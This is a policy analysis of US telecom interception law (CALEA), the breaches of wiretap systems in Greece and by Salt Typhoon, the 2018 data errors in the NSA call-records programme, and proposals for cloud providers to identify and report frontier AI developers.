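Small carriers had little power over the equipment makers they depended on. In comments to the FCC, some said manufacturers would not develop a custom system for a small carrier before they had one for a larger market. Others asked for later deadlines based on carrier size, or for no fixed deadline. In 2005 the FCC had raised the possibility of exempting small and rural broadband providers from some duties.

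In 2006, the Federal Communications Commission set the same deadline for every broadband and internet telephony provider. It argued that different deadlines would distort competition and drive criminals to the networks that complied last. It also ruled that the law did not allow extensions for equipment installed on or after 25 October 1998, which included most internet equipment.

A carrier could still ask the government to pay if compliance would cause "significant difficulty or expense". But it had to show that this was true of every possible solution, and pay a $5,200 filing fee. The FCC refused to let small carriers save money by filing together, because each carrier's costs and equipment were different. However, it said that a small rural carrier with little money might need to examine only one solution. If the FCC granted a request, the Justice Department could pay for the changes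 or decline to. If it declined, the carrier counted as compliant without making them.

Many small carriers could instead hire a "trusted third party", a company that handles court orders, runs the interceptions and delivers the results. The FCC allowed this but did not require it. The carrier remains legally responsible if its contractor misses a deadline or exposes a customer's data.

One internet telephony company told auditors that it had agreed to pay such a contractor about $100,000 to develop its system, $14,000 to $15,000 a month after that, and $2,000 for each interception. The first year would cost about $274,000 before any wiretaps, which is about $27 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers and 27 cents for one with a million. These customer numbers are hypothetical, and a contractor might charge a smaller client less. The internet telephony providers that the auditors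 interviewed had not yet received any requests for interceptions.

Some companies told the FCC that contractors would save money because they could spread their costs over many clients. Others doubted contractors would be cheaper than in-house systems. The Justice Department worried that carriers would use contractors to shift costs to the police.

### Whether the law concentrated the market

We don't have good evidence on whether CALEA helped large carriers gain market share, though the costs for small internet telephony companies make it plausible. The industry was consolidating: SBC bought AT&T in 2005, took its name and then acquired BellSouth. But carriers also merge to combine their networks and customers, and these companies were already very large. A convincing study would have to compare small carriers covered by the law with similar ones outside it, much as Ağca and colleagues compared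 banks in different counties. This is difficult because the FCC set a single deadline for all the newly covered companies. Internet telephony services that did not connect fully to the telephone network could serve as a comparison group, but they also differed from the covered companies in other ways.

The law more clearly moved some sensitive work to outside companies, where a contractor with several clients has access to several networks. It is uncertain how concentrated that business became. The FCC required broadband and internet telephony providers to report how they planned to comply, but it kept the reports, which might have helped answer this, confidential. There were already few manufacturers of interception software. The FBI bought its licences from companies that supplied over 90 percent of US telecom equipment lines.

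This matters for security because hackers have since exploited carriers' interception systems, according to press reports cited by the digital rights group EFF (2024). A small carrier may still be safer with a specialist contractor than with a system its own staff rarely use. But a break-in at the contractor could expose wiretaps at every carrier it serves. The FCC recognised in 2006 that some contractors, such as foreign-owned ones, might need extra security rules, but it put off deciding.

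## Intruders in the interception systems: Vodafone Greece and Salt Typhoon

The best-documented abuse of a carrier's wiretap functions happened in Greece. Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* by Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructs the break-in from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

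### A wiretap function without a control system

Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Software inside each switch did the tapping. Ericsson also sold a separate management system, where a carrier's staff entered each court order. The management system listed the wiretaps that staff had requested, and the switch listed the wiretaps it was running. An auditor could find abuse by comparing the two lists, because a wiretap that appeared only on the switch's list was probably illegal.

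Vodafone had not bought the management system, but its switch upgrade in early 2003 included the tapping software. Vodafone then had a wiretap function with no record of legitimate wiretaps to check it against, and probably no staff assigned to watch it.

Prevelakis and Spinellis think this helped the intruders stay hidden, but the intruders were also very skilled. Their program had about 6,500 lines of code and altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 software modules in a switch. It started wiretaps directly and stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory, so they never appeared on the switch's list. An auditor might therefore have found nothing even if Vodafone had owned the management system. The program also hid itself from the commands technicians used to see what was running.

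The switches sent copies of the tapped calls to "shadow" mobile phones that the intruders had registered that summer. The intruders also received automatic text messages with their targets' locations.

### Discovery and lost evidence

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their program, and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers looked at the copies that each switch regularly makes of its memory and found the tapped numbers, then the program. They told Vodafone on 4 March.

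Vodafone's technicians isolated the program on 7 March, and the chief executive ordered them to remove it the next day. If Vodafone had left it running, the police might have located the shadow phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis say the removal almost certainly warned the intruders. But according to their timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, so the intruders may already have known they had been discovered.

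On 9 March, Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died in an apparent suicide. His family doubted that he had killed himself, and investigators found no proof that he was involved in the wiretaps.

More evidence disappeared during the investigation. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the switches' management controls. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. It also destroyed one site's visitor books once the normal six-month retention period ended. The switches' own logs went back only five days because Vodafone used the storage space for billing data. The police could have seized the equipment but apparently feared disrupting the phone network.

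In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. The Register (2007) reported that the police had arrested nobody by July 2007. Some people suspected insiders at Vodafone or at Intracom, a Greek company that wrote much of the software for Ericsson's switches, and others suspected American intelligence agencies. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had served at the US embassy in Athens, but a warrant is only an accusation. The parliamentary testimony doesn't show whether the intruders had help from inside Vodafone, how many calls they listened to or whether they recorded any.

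Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that fining the carrier in such cases encourages companies to hide break-ins. They would prefer regulators to supervise phone networks like airlines, with regular checks before anything goes wrong.

In the Greek case, intruders took over a lawful interception function that Greek law had not clearly required Vodafone to have. The decree that set out Greece's interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone's chief executive told the government about the wiretaps. Vodafone had the function because it came with a standard upgrade. Manufacturers build such functions largely because CALEA and similar laws elsewhere require carriers to have them. So a mandate in one country can create a weakness in another, where the carrier may not know it has an interception function to protect.

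### What Salt Typhoon took

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American internet providers. The group infiltrated at least eight US communications companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and says the hackers had access for years.

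The Salt Typhoon hackers obtained call records, which show whom a person spoke to, when, for how long and from where. In some cases they also intercepted calls and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance, Senator Chuck Schumer and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

The hackers targeted those 150 people, but they may also have learned whom the US government was wiretapping. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, said the hackers had copied certain information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The agencies did not say how much, or whether it included a complete list of wiretap targets at any carrier.

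### A way in or a prize

Critics of CALEA often merge two claims about Salt Typhoon. One is that the hackers got into the networks through the interception systems the law requires. The other is that they got in some other way and then targeted those systems for what they contained.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group, stated without qualification that the hack succeeded by exploiting a system that carriers had built to comply with CALEA. EFF, relying on uncertain early press reports, wrote more cautiously that the hackers had "apparently compromised" the path for law enforcement access. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, the security expert Schneier (2024) summarised the Wall Street Journal's story, writing that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems. He guessed from the story's wording that they had attacked one of the companies that handle wiretap requests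 for carriers. Officials have since published nothing that supports that guess.

Later evidence suggests that the attackers got in by more ordinary means. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies published a joint advisory on the Chinese campaign. The FCC cites it as finding that the attackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need any previously undisclosed flaw. The flaws the agencies listed were in routers and other general network equipment.

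The evidence therefore supports the second claim much better than the first. Officials have not published an account of each break-in, so the hackers could still have entered at least one carrier through an interception system. It is also unclear whether they used the carriers' wiretap functions to capture calls and texts, as the intruders in Athens did.

Even as a prize, the interception systems explain only part of the damage:

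| What the hackers obtained | Would carriers have had it without CALEA? |
|---|---|
| Call records | Yes, carriers keep them for billing and other business purposes |
| Some calls and text messages | Yes, they cross the network anyway, though a built-in wiretap function makes them easier to capture |
| Information about court-ordered surveillance | Partly, because carriers already carried out wiretap orders before 1994 |

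The surveillance information may still have been the most valuable part to China. A spy service that knows whom the FBI is wiretapping can tell which of its own agents the FBI has found. Any system that involves carriers in wiretapping would leave them with some records of the wiretaps. But CALEA encouraged carriers to run wiretaps from central computer systems, which an intruder in another country can reach far more easily than a wire on a terminal post.

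### The breach of the FBI's wiretap network

Wiretap information can also leak from the agency that receives it. On 17 February 2026 the FBI opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network was unclassified, but it contained data about calls, the results of surveillance and personal details of people under investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026).

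In March the FBI told CNN that it had "identified and addressed suspicious activities" (Underhill, 2026, *FBI Investigates Suspicious Activity in Surveillance Platform*). By early April it had concluded that the breach was a "major incident". Under federal law, a major incident is a breach that is likely to affect national security or that exposes a vast amount of personal information (CPO Magazine, *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident*).

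The evidence that China was responsible is weaker. SOFX's *FBI Wiretap Network Breach May Have Exposed China’s Own U.S. Spy Operations* (2026) attributes the suspicion to an unnamed congressional aide and two unnamed US officials.

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely carried out several recent intrusions into government systems with an advanced AI hacking tool. The systems included sensitive networks used by the FBI and the CIA, according to Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Officials and security specialists expect hacking to get worse because AI is making both petty criminals and intelligence agencies better at it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the reported intrusions included the February breach or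 reached any other wiretap system.

The February breach shows a risk that comes with any duty to give information to the government. When an agency collects surveillance results from many carriers, intruders can find them all in one place. FinCEN's database of bank reports carries the same risk. The breach doesn't show that CALEA equipment at carriers is unsafe, because the breached network belonged to the FBI.

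### Warnings before Salt Typhoon

Security experts had predicted such intrusions for years. EFF opposed extending CALEA to the internet and warned, almost 20 years before Salt Typhoon, that technology that makes networks easy to wiretap also exposes their users to attackers.

The Greek case gave the critics a real example. According to Spinellis's post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, the computer security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin argued in 2007 that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and sound procedures, and added that the logs that expose an intruder may exist for reasons unrelated to security. In Athens, undelivered text messages exposed the intruders.

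The US government also had evidence from its own tests. According to Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, the agency tested CALEA-compliant switches before the Defense Department could use them and found security problems in every one. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who studies surveillance, has reported his account.

This result is striking but second-hand, and the NSA has not published the tests. We don't know how many switches it examined, how serious the problems were or whether the manufacturers fixed them. Telephone switches are also so complex that testers might find problems in any of them. To show that the wiretap functions were to blame, the NSA would need to have compared these switches with similar ones that lacked such functions.

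### Whether carriers can make lawful access safe

Defenders of lawful access reply that the carriers' basic security was at fault. According to The Record, Biden administration officials said the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese" if carriers had followed minimum practices. These include installing security updates promptly, watching for unusual activity and requiring administrators to prove their identity with more than a password. Repealing CALEA would not protect the call records of a carrier that neglects these practices.

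Carriers can also protect the interception systems themselves. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest that a carrier look for statistical links between calls to different numbers. This check could have revealed that the shadow phones received a call whenever a tapped phone was in use. They also recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder who controls a switch cannot alter the evidence. Vodafone had all the information it needed to find the wiretaps months earlier, but nobody examined it for that purpose.

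These measures would make abuse harder but not impossible. The intruders in Athens rewrote the software that Vodafone's technicians relied on, and a determined intelligence agency might defeat a monitoring computer too.

Interception systems also conflict with encryption, and better security practices can't remove that conflict. Vodafone's network encrypted calls between the phone and the nearest base station but not in the core of the network, where the intruders worked. If phones encrypted calls from one caller to the other, neither spies nor police could capture anything useful with a wiretap in the core. According to EPIC, the FBI itself advised Americans after Salt Typhoon to use messaging services with this kind of encryption.

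Better basic security would probably have limited Salt Typhoon more than repealing CALEA would have. But some intruders will get through even good defences, and a built-in wiretap function gives them more to steal and a ready-made tool for eavesdropping.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

Section 105 of CALEA, on the security of interception, requires a carrier to ensure that an interception "within its switching premises" can be started only with lawful authorisation and the participation of one of the carrier's own employees. Congress seems to have been thinking mainly of police or employees who might run wiretaps without a court order.

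On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC interpreted section 105 much more broadly. It reasoned that a carrier's duty to ensure that only authorised interceptions take place also requires it to keep out foreign hackers. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and fixing known flaws. Carriers had to take these precautions across the whole company, because an intruder can reach a well-protected switch through an office computer, a customer website or a supplier.

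FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel presented the ruling as a response to the recent intrusions, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Announces Agency Action*. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to adopt plans for managing cybersecurity risks and to certify every year that they had done so.

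Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and on 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, it did so by two votes to one. It also dropped the proposed rules. The FCC gave several legal reasons:

- Section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, and the January ruling had applied it to entire companies.
- Most courts that have considered the question take "interception" to mean capturing a communication as it travels. Many of the required precautions also protect stored data, which section 105 does not cover.
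- Only courts can enforce CALEA directly. The FCC can enforce its own rules under the law, but it has to write them first, and it had issued the January ruling without asking for public comment.

The point about switching premises is strong because those words are in the statute. But it doesn't rebut the practical argument that nobody can secure a switch while neglecting the systems connected to it. Section 105 remains in force, so carriers must still guard against unauthorised wiretaps at their switches, though they no longer have a duty under CALEA to secure the rest of their networks.

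The FCC also argued that the ruling was bad policy because it treated all carriers alike, whatever their size or risk, and did not specify which flaws to fix first. It preferred voluntary cooperation and pointed out that carriers had agreed to install updates faster, tighten access controls and share more information about threats. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the decision and said the January ruling had only made it harder for carriers to keep their networks safe.

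Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the reversal, replied that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers". The FCC had listed security requirements that already applied to carriers under other laws, and she pointed out that these had not stopped Salt Typhoon. That could also be an argument against adding more requirements, unless the new ones address the weaknesses the hackers used. The January ruling addressed some of those weaknesses by covering known flaws that carriers had failed to fix.

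The FCC's evidence that voluntary cooperation was working came largely from a letter by the trade associations' lawyers, who wrote that some carriers had made improvements "where practical". The FCC cited no independent tests, so it was relying on the carriers' own account, much as the FBI had in the 2000s.

*Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a GAO opinion issued in July, concluded that the reversal was a rule and that the FCC should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was only withdrawing an earlier interpretation. GAO has no power to overturn the reversal, so its opinion did not restore the January ruling.

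### The voluntary security bill

On 24 September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which relies on voluntary standards. The bill would create a working group in the Commerce Department with members from government, large and small carriers, equipment makers, cloud and software companies, and universities. The group would have 18 months to write best practices and would review them every two years and after major incidents, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). A carrier could pay an independent assessor to certify that it follows the practices.

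Cruz argued that federal mandates soon go out of date and that voluntary practices can keep up with new threats better. Warner, who had criticised the FCC's reversal, called the bill "a good start". He and other Democrats had warned that voluntary codes without penalties would let China's hacking continue.

Certification would have an outsider check whether carriers had done what they claimed, so customers and regulators would not have to rely only on the carriers' promises, as they do now. But carriers with poor security have the least reason to apply, and the same problem probably affected the FBI's voluntary survey of 2005.

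EPIC objects to other parts of the bill. Its director wrote in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* (November 2026) that the bill would limit companies' legal liability and states' power to act against them. If so, the bill could weaken one of the few remaining penalties for poor security.

Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 18 November 2026, while Democrats boycotted the meeting in a dispute over an FCC nominee. The bill's future is uncertain because Democrats will control the committee from January, according to *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

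## The NSA phone-records programme and carriers' data errors

For years the NSA collected call records in bulk from telephone carriers, which keep them for billing, and searched them for signs of terrorism. Congress curtailed the practice after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 left the records with the carriers and allowed the agency only to query them, according to PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions*.

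The NSA ended bulk collection on 28 November 2015. It still had to keep the old records because of pending lawsuits, but a court barred it from using them for anything else.

### How two steps reached so many people

Suppose an NSA analyst learns the phone number of a suspected international terrorist. The agency asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve a search on that number, and must give specific reasons for its suspicion. It then sends the number to the carriers, which return records of the suspect's calls. The agency finds the numbers of the suspect's contacts in those records and sends them to the carriers without the court approving them, and the carriers return records of the contacts' calls as well.

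*The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes this programme as a concession the law's sponsors made to win the intelligence agencies' support. The records could show phone numbers, the serial numbers of phones and SIM cards, and the time and length of calls. The law excluded what people said, customers' names and addresses, and phones' locations.

ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, gives an example in its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* of how one approved phone number can produce thousands of records. A suspect uses the approved number to phone two people, each of whom phones two others, making seven phones and six pairs of callers. If each pair makes 500 calls and the carriers supply a record for both ends of each call, the NSA receives 6,000 records.

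Real phones have many more contacts. Suppose that the NSA has 40 targets with one phone each, that every phone has been in touch with 200 others, and that each pair has made 50 calls. At two records per call, the targets' own calls produce 800,000 records. Their contacts' calls produce 160 million, if none of the contacts overlap. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the official total for 2016:

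| Year | Court orders | Targets | Records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

The totals include duplicates, foreign numbers and marketing calls, so they greatly overstate how many people the searches reached. The last figure for 2018 is also inflated because some of that year's records came from orders approved in 2017, and because the NSA requested some records again after deleting its first copies.

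Records more than tripled in 2017, although the number of targets fell slightly. An intelligence spokesman quoted in SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* said the likely reason was that the number of approved search terms and the amount of data carriers keep vary from year to year. Because the search has two steps, small changes have large effects. In the invented example, raising each phone's contacts from 200 to 375 would multiply the records by three and a half.

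### The errors of 2018

On 16 February 2018, NSA analysts noticed an anomaly in one carrier's records. The carrier later confirmed that some of the records were inaccurate, and the NSA concluded that some went beyond what the court had authorised, according to the ACLU (2019), a civil liberties group that obtained internal documents through a lawsuit. The documents also mention a violation in November 2017 but give few details.

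On 23 May the agency began to delete every record it had received under the programme since 2015, and it told the public five weeks later. NSA (2018) blamed "technical irregularities" in the carriers' data and said that it could not feasibly pick out the records it was entitled to keep. CBS News put the number of deleted records at almost 700 million. The real figure was probably higher, because that is roughly the total for 2016 and 2017 alone, and the agency also deleted records from early 2018.

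The NSA said in June that it had dealt with the root cause, but around 3 October a carrier again began sending erroneous records. The agency stopped taking that carrier's data until the carrier said it had solved the problem. The new fault may have been different, since ODNI later wrote only that the "specific problem" behind the deletion had been addressed.

The NSA also relied on the inaccurate information in later surveillance requests, which the court approved before the NSA told it about the errors. An office that reports to the director of national intelligence found a "significant impact on civil liberties and privacy". Redactions hide whether the NSA monitored anyone by mistake, and the documents contain no mention of anyone notifying the people affected.

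### Why the agency could not separate good records from bad

Neither the NSA nor the carriers have published a full technical explanation, but the design of the searches suggests why a small error was so hard to remove. Suppose a carrier's reply lists 200 contacts, and two of the numbers are wrong. The NSA sends all 200 numbers back, and each of those phones has 200 contacts. Of the 40,000 results, 400 come from the two wrong numbers.

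The share of bad results is still 1 percent, but there are now 400 of them. Each may be an accurate record of a real call, and bad only because the NSA had no authority to collect it. To find these records, the agency would have to trace each record back to the contact that led to it and check whether that contact was real. Greg Nojeim, a civil liberties lawyer, told FCW, a publication on government technology, that one bad record at the first step could generate a huge number at the second.

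The NSA ran automatic checks and did not store records that failed them. These checks can catch a missing digit or an impossible date, but they cannot show that a call between two real numbers never took place. When two callers used different carriers, the agency could in principle compare the carriers' records, but if they didn't match, it needed the carriers to determine which was wrong. In February a carrier had to confirm that its records were inaccurate, and in October the agency again depended on a carrier to say that the fault was gone.

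### Business records as evidence

Nothing in the public record suggests that the carriers wanted to send too much or hide anything. They were answering specific requests under court orders, so they had no reason to file defensively as banks do. They also stood to gain much less from the suspects than TD Bank did from customers who deposited large amounts of cash.

But the carriers had little reason to make their records more accurate than their own business required. A wrong entry may not matter to a carrier if it doesn't change the bill. On a plan with unlimited calls, for example, a customer pays the same whether the records show 50 calls or 60. Customers can complain about a wrong charge, but nobody outside the carrier and the government sees the records that go to the NSA. Bank customers likewise never see the SARs filed on them.

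This is the most plausible explanation for the poor data, but "technical irregularities" could also refer to a fault in the software that carriers used to answer the NSA's requests. Either way, a company can keep records that are good enough for billing and still send the government misleading ones. The same could be true of a cloud provider's logs of which customers used which chips.

Business records appeal to governments partly because they are easy to obtain. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that collecting the numbers a person dials is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, so it doesn't require a warrant. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, relied on this case when it concluded in 2020 that the phone-records programme had been constitutional. That conclusion has no bearing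 on whether the records were accurate, and two of the board's members questioned whether the constitutional analysis was useful, since the programme had already stopped.

### What the programme produced

From 2016 to 2018 the NSA received more than 1.1 billion records, counting duplicates. PCLOB found that in four years the agency wrote 15 intelligence reports that used them. The NSA called this number extremely low and said it would expect a programme of similar length and cost to produce thousands or tens of thousands.

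One report followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The others covered people suspected of links to terrorism, such as an alleged recruiter for Islamic State. The 14 reports that the Board's staff read were mostly charts of a person's contacts.

The FBI received all 15 and later checked whether they had told it anything new:

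| What the FBI found | Reports |
|---|---|
| The information was already in its files | 11 |
| It had obtained the same information through other legal process | 2 |
| The information was new, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation | 1 |
| The information was new, and it vetted one person but took no further action | 1 |

The overlap is unsurprising because the FBI can get a suspect's direct contacts with a grand jury subpoena or other legal tools. If one of those contacts looks important, agents can seek another order for that person's records. This takes longer than an automatic second step, but an agent must decide at each stage whether the next person is worth investigating.

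The report that led to an investigation used records of a target's direct contacts and information from another source. Nothing in the declassified text indicates that records of those contacts' own contacts contributed to the report, although they probably made up nearly all the records. Parts of the text remain secret, so these records may still have contributed.

Counting reports may undervalue a programme meant for emergencies. After an attack, investigators want to know quickly whether the attacker had accomplices, and finding none is useful even if it produces no new case. The Board had the impression that the NSA felt it had to use every available tool in case one revealed an unknown plot. But the agency told the Board that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole network, because people also communicate in other ways. The agency also knew about the errors and was reluctant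 to rely on the records alone.

Neither agency knew of any feedback from readers when the reports came out. The FBI did its review only later, so for years the NSA had little evidence of whether the programme was helping anyone. Banks also complain that they get little feedback on their suspicious activity reports (SARs).

The number of searches was also a poor guide. The NSA estimated that its analysts used 31,196 search terms linked to Americans in 2017 and 164,682 in 2018, a fivefold increase in the year that it deleted its records. But analysts searched several databases at once, often with terms that weren't phone numbers and so couldn't have matched a phone record.

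### Whether oversight worked

Defenders of the programme can argue that the safeguards worked. The NSA's own analysts spotted the errors. The agency informed the congressional intelligence committees within two months, and notified PCLOB and the Justice Department, which told the court. It deleted all the records, including those it might have been entitled to keep, and reviewed its intelligence reports to make sure they relied on properly obtained data. In 2019 it suspended the programme.

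This is a much better record than TD Bank's, where managers knew about a monitoring gap for years and left it open. The programme also had unusually close supervision. A court approved each target, and an annual public report gave the number of records. The legal authority had an expiry date, which Congress extended only to 15 March 2020, so the government had to explain why it still wanted the power. The Trump administration asked Congress to make the authority permanent even though the programme had stopped.

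Critics reply that the agency should not have needed to delete three years of records. EFF (2018) saw the deletion as part of a pattern in which the NSA blames technical problems when it fails to obey the law. The ACLU pointed out that the second error came only months after the agency had said the cause was fixed, and urged Congress to end the programme for good.

The safeguards limited the damage, but they took effect late. Analysts found the faults by noticing odd-looking data, a method that cannot reveal errors that look normal. The NSA discarded all records back to 2015, which suggests it could not be sure when the bad records began. PCLOB published its findings after the NSA had suspended the programme, so outside reviewers did not end it.

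A larger system would be difficult to supervise this closely. The NSA had 94 court orders to account for in three years, while FinCEN receives millions of SARs a year from thousands of firms. The NSA could also delete its records without much harm to its work, because few investigations depended on them. An agency that had built hundreds of cases on faulty data would have a strong reason to keep it.

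## The proposal to make cloud providers identify and report frontier AI developers

The NSA's phone-records programme used data that carriers already kept for billing, and the main proposals for overseeing AI through the cloud would also start from billing data. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that American cloud providers check the identity of every customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, and report risky customers to the government.

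Egan and Heim proposed the reporting requirement for two main reasons. US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but not from renting the same chips over the internet. The US government also had no independent way to learn who was training the most powerful models domestically. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push business to foreign clouds. They pointed out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

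### What the scheme takes from banking

Under the scheme, a provider would estimate from its billing records how many operations each customer's chips perform. A customer on course to pass a set total would have to say in general terms what it wanted the chips for and name its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check the names against official registers, keep the details on file and watch for changes, such as when a customer that said it would run a finished model seems to be training a new one.

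The provider would report a customer that passed the threshold only if the customer also matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined. Possible signs include a name on a sanctions list, an unclear source of funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Deciding whether a company has "significant ties to a country of concern" takes much more judgment than checking a name against a list, and a provider that fears a fine might report every doubtful case, as many banks do.

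Egan and Heim say that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. They therefore want substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and they suggest rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks on customers. They also want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, so that developers cannot avoid the rules by moving to a country with weaker ones.

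These lessons come mostly from the period when banks reported too little. The later problem of defensive filing gets much less attention, although the heavy penalties that Egan and Heim recommend could cause it.

They acknowledge that bank compliance is expensive, citing an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. That estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, the software seller whose figures for small banks look too high. They expect a cloud scheme to cost far less because it would cover very few customers. They suggest setting the first threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A customer spending that much usually negotiates with a sales team, which may already check the customer's ability to pay. Most other customers use so much less compute that there should be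 few borderline cases. The affected providers would also be some of the world's richest companies.

This argument is convincing for a threshold close to the frontier. However, training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more developers each year, as Egan and Heim acknowledged.

### Four roles for a provider

Egan and Heim developed the idea with six other researchers in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives providers four roles:

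| Role | What the provider does | What data it uses | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guards its buildings, updates its equipment and keeps customers' systems apart | Its own surveillance and access controls | Mostly stays with the provider |
| Keeping records | Stores information about customers and their use of chips | Names, payment details, chips rented and hours used | The government, when it has legal grounds to ask; policy makers could also get anonymous totals |
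| Verifying activity | Compares what customers declare with what their chips seem to be doing | Identity documents, declarations, and power and network readings | The provider, which tells the regulator about apparent violations |
| Enforcing rules | Slows, pauses or cuts off a customer's access | Its own checks, or information from the authorities | The regulator, which may investigate further |

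Providers already do much of the first two jobs. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic intruders, but not government-backed hackers, who have strong reasons to steal a frontier model.

In many cases, the provider would keep its records until an agency asked for them, as carriers do with call records. A regulator could still require automatic reports of significant events, such as very large training runs. Leaving the records with providers avoids creating a central database like FinCEN's that intruders could steal, but it also prevents officials from searching for patterns across providers.

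Verification takes more work. Suppose a customer says it is training several small models that don't need to be reported. The provider would check whether the chips appear to be running separate jobs or a single large one, and would refer the case to the regulator if the evidence contradicted the customer's claim. Enforcement is the only role that makes a provider a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense.

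### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider has a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can falsify much of this. The provider's own records of chip use and of how the chips are connected are much harder to falsify. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. The six commercial providers interviewed for *Governing Through the Cloud* often used such readings to understand what customers were running.

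Providers do not normally look at customers' code, training data or models. Some also sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware that makes it technically impossible for the provider to see them. A provider therefore cannot check whether a customer is training a model on sensitive data such as the genetic sequences of viruses, let alone predict what the finished model will be able to do. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove particular facts about a training run, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else, but researchers have done little work on this for training.

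Even the total compute a customer uses can overstate how much went into its final training run, because developers run many experiments first. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total use could be two to four times that of the final run. A customer that has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that.

### How many chips the threshold takes

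The best-known reporting threshold for training is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies each chip does about half as much useful work. Newer, faster chips would reduce the number needed.

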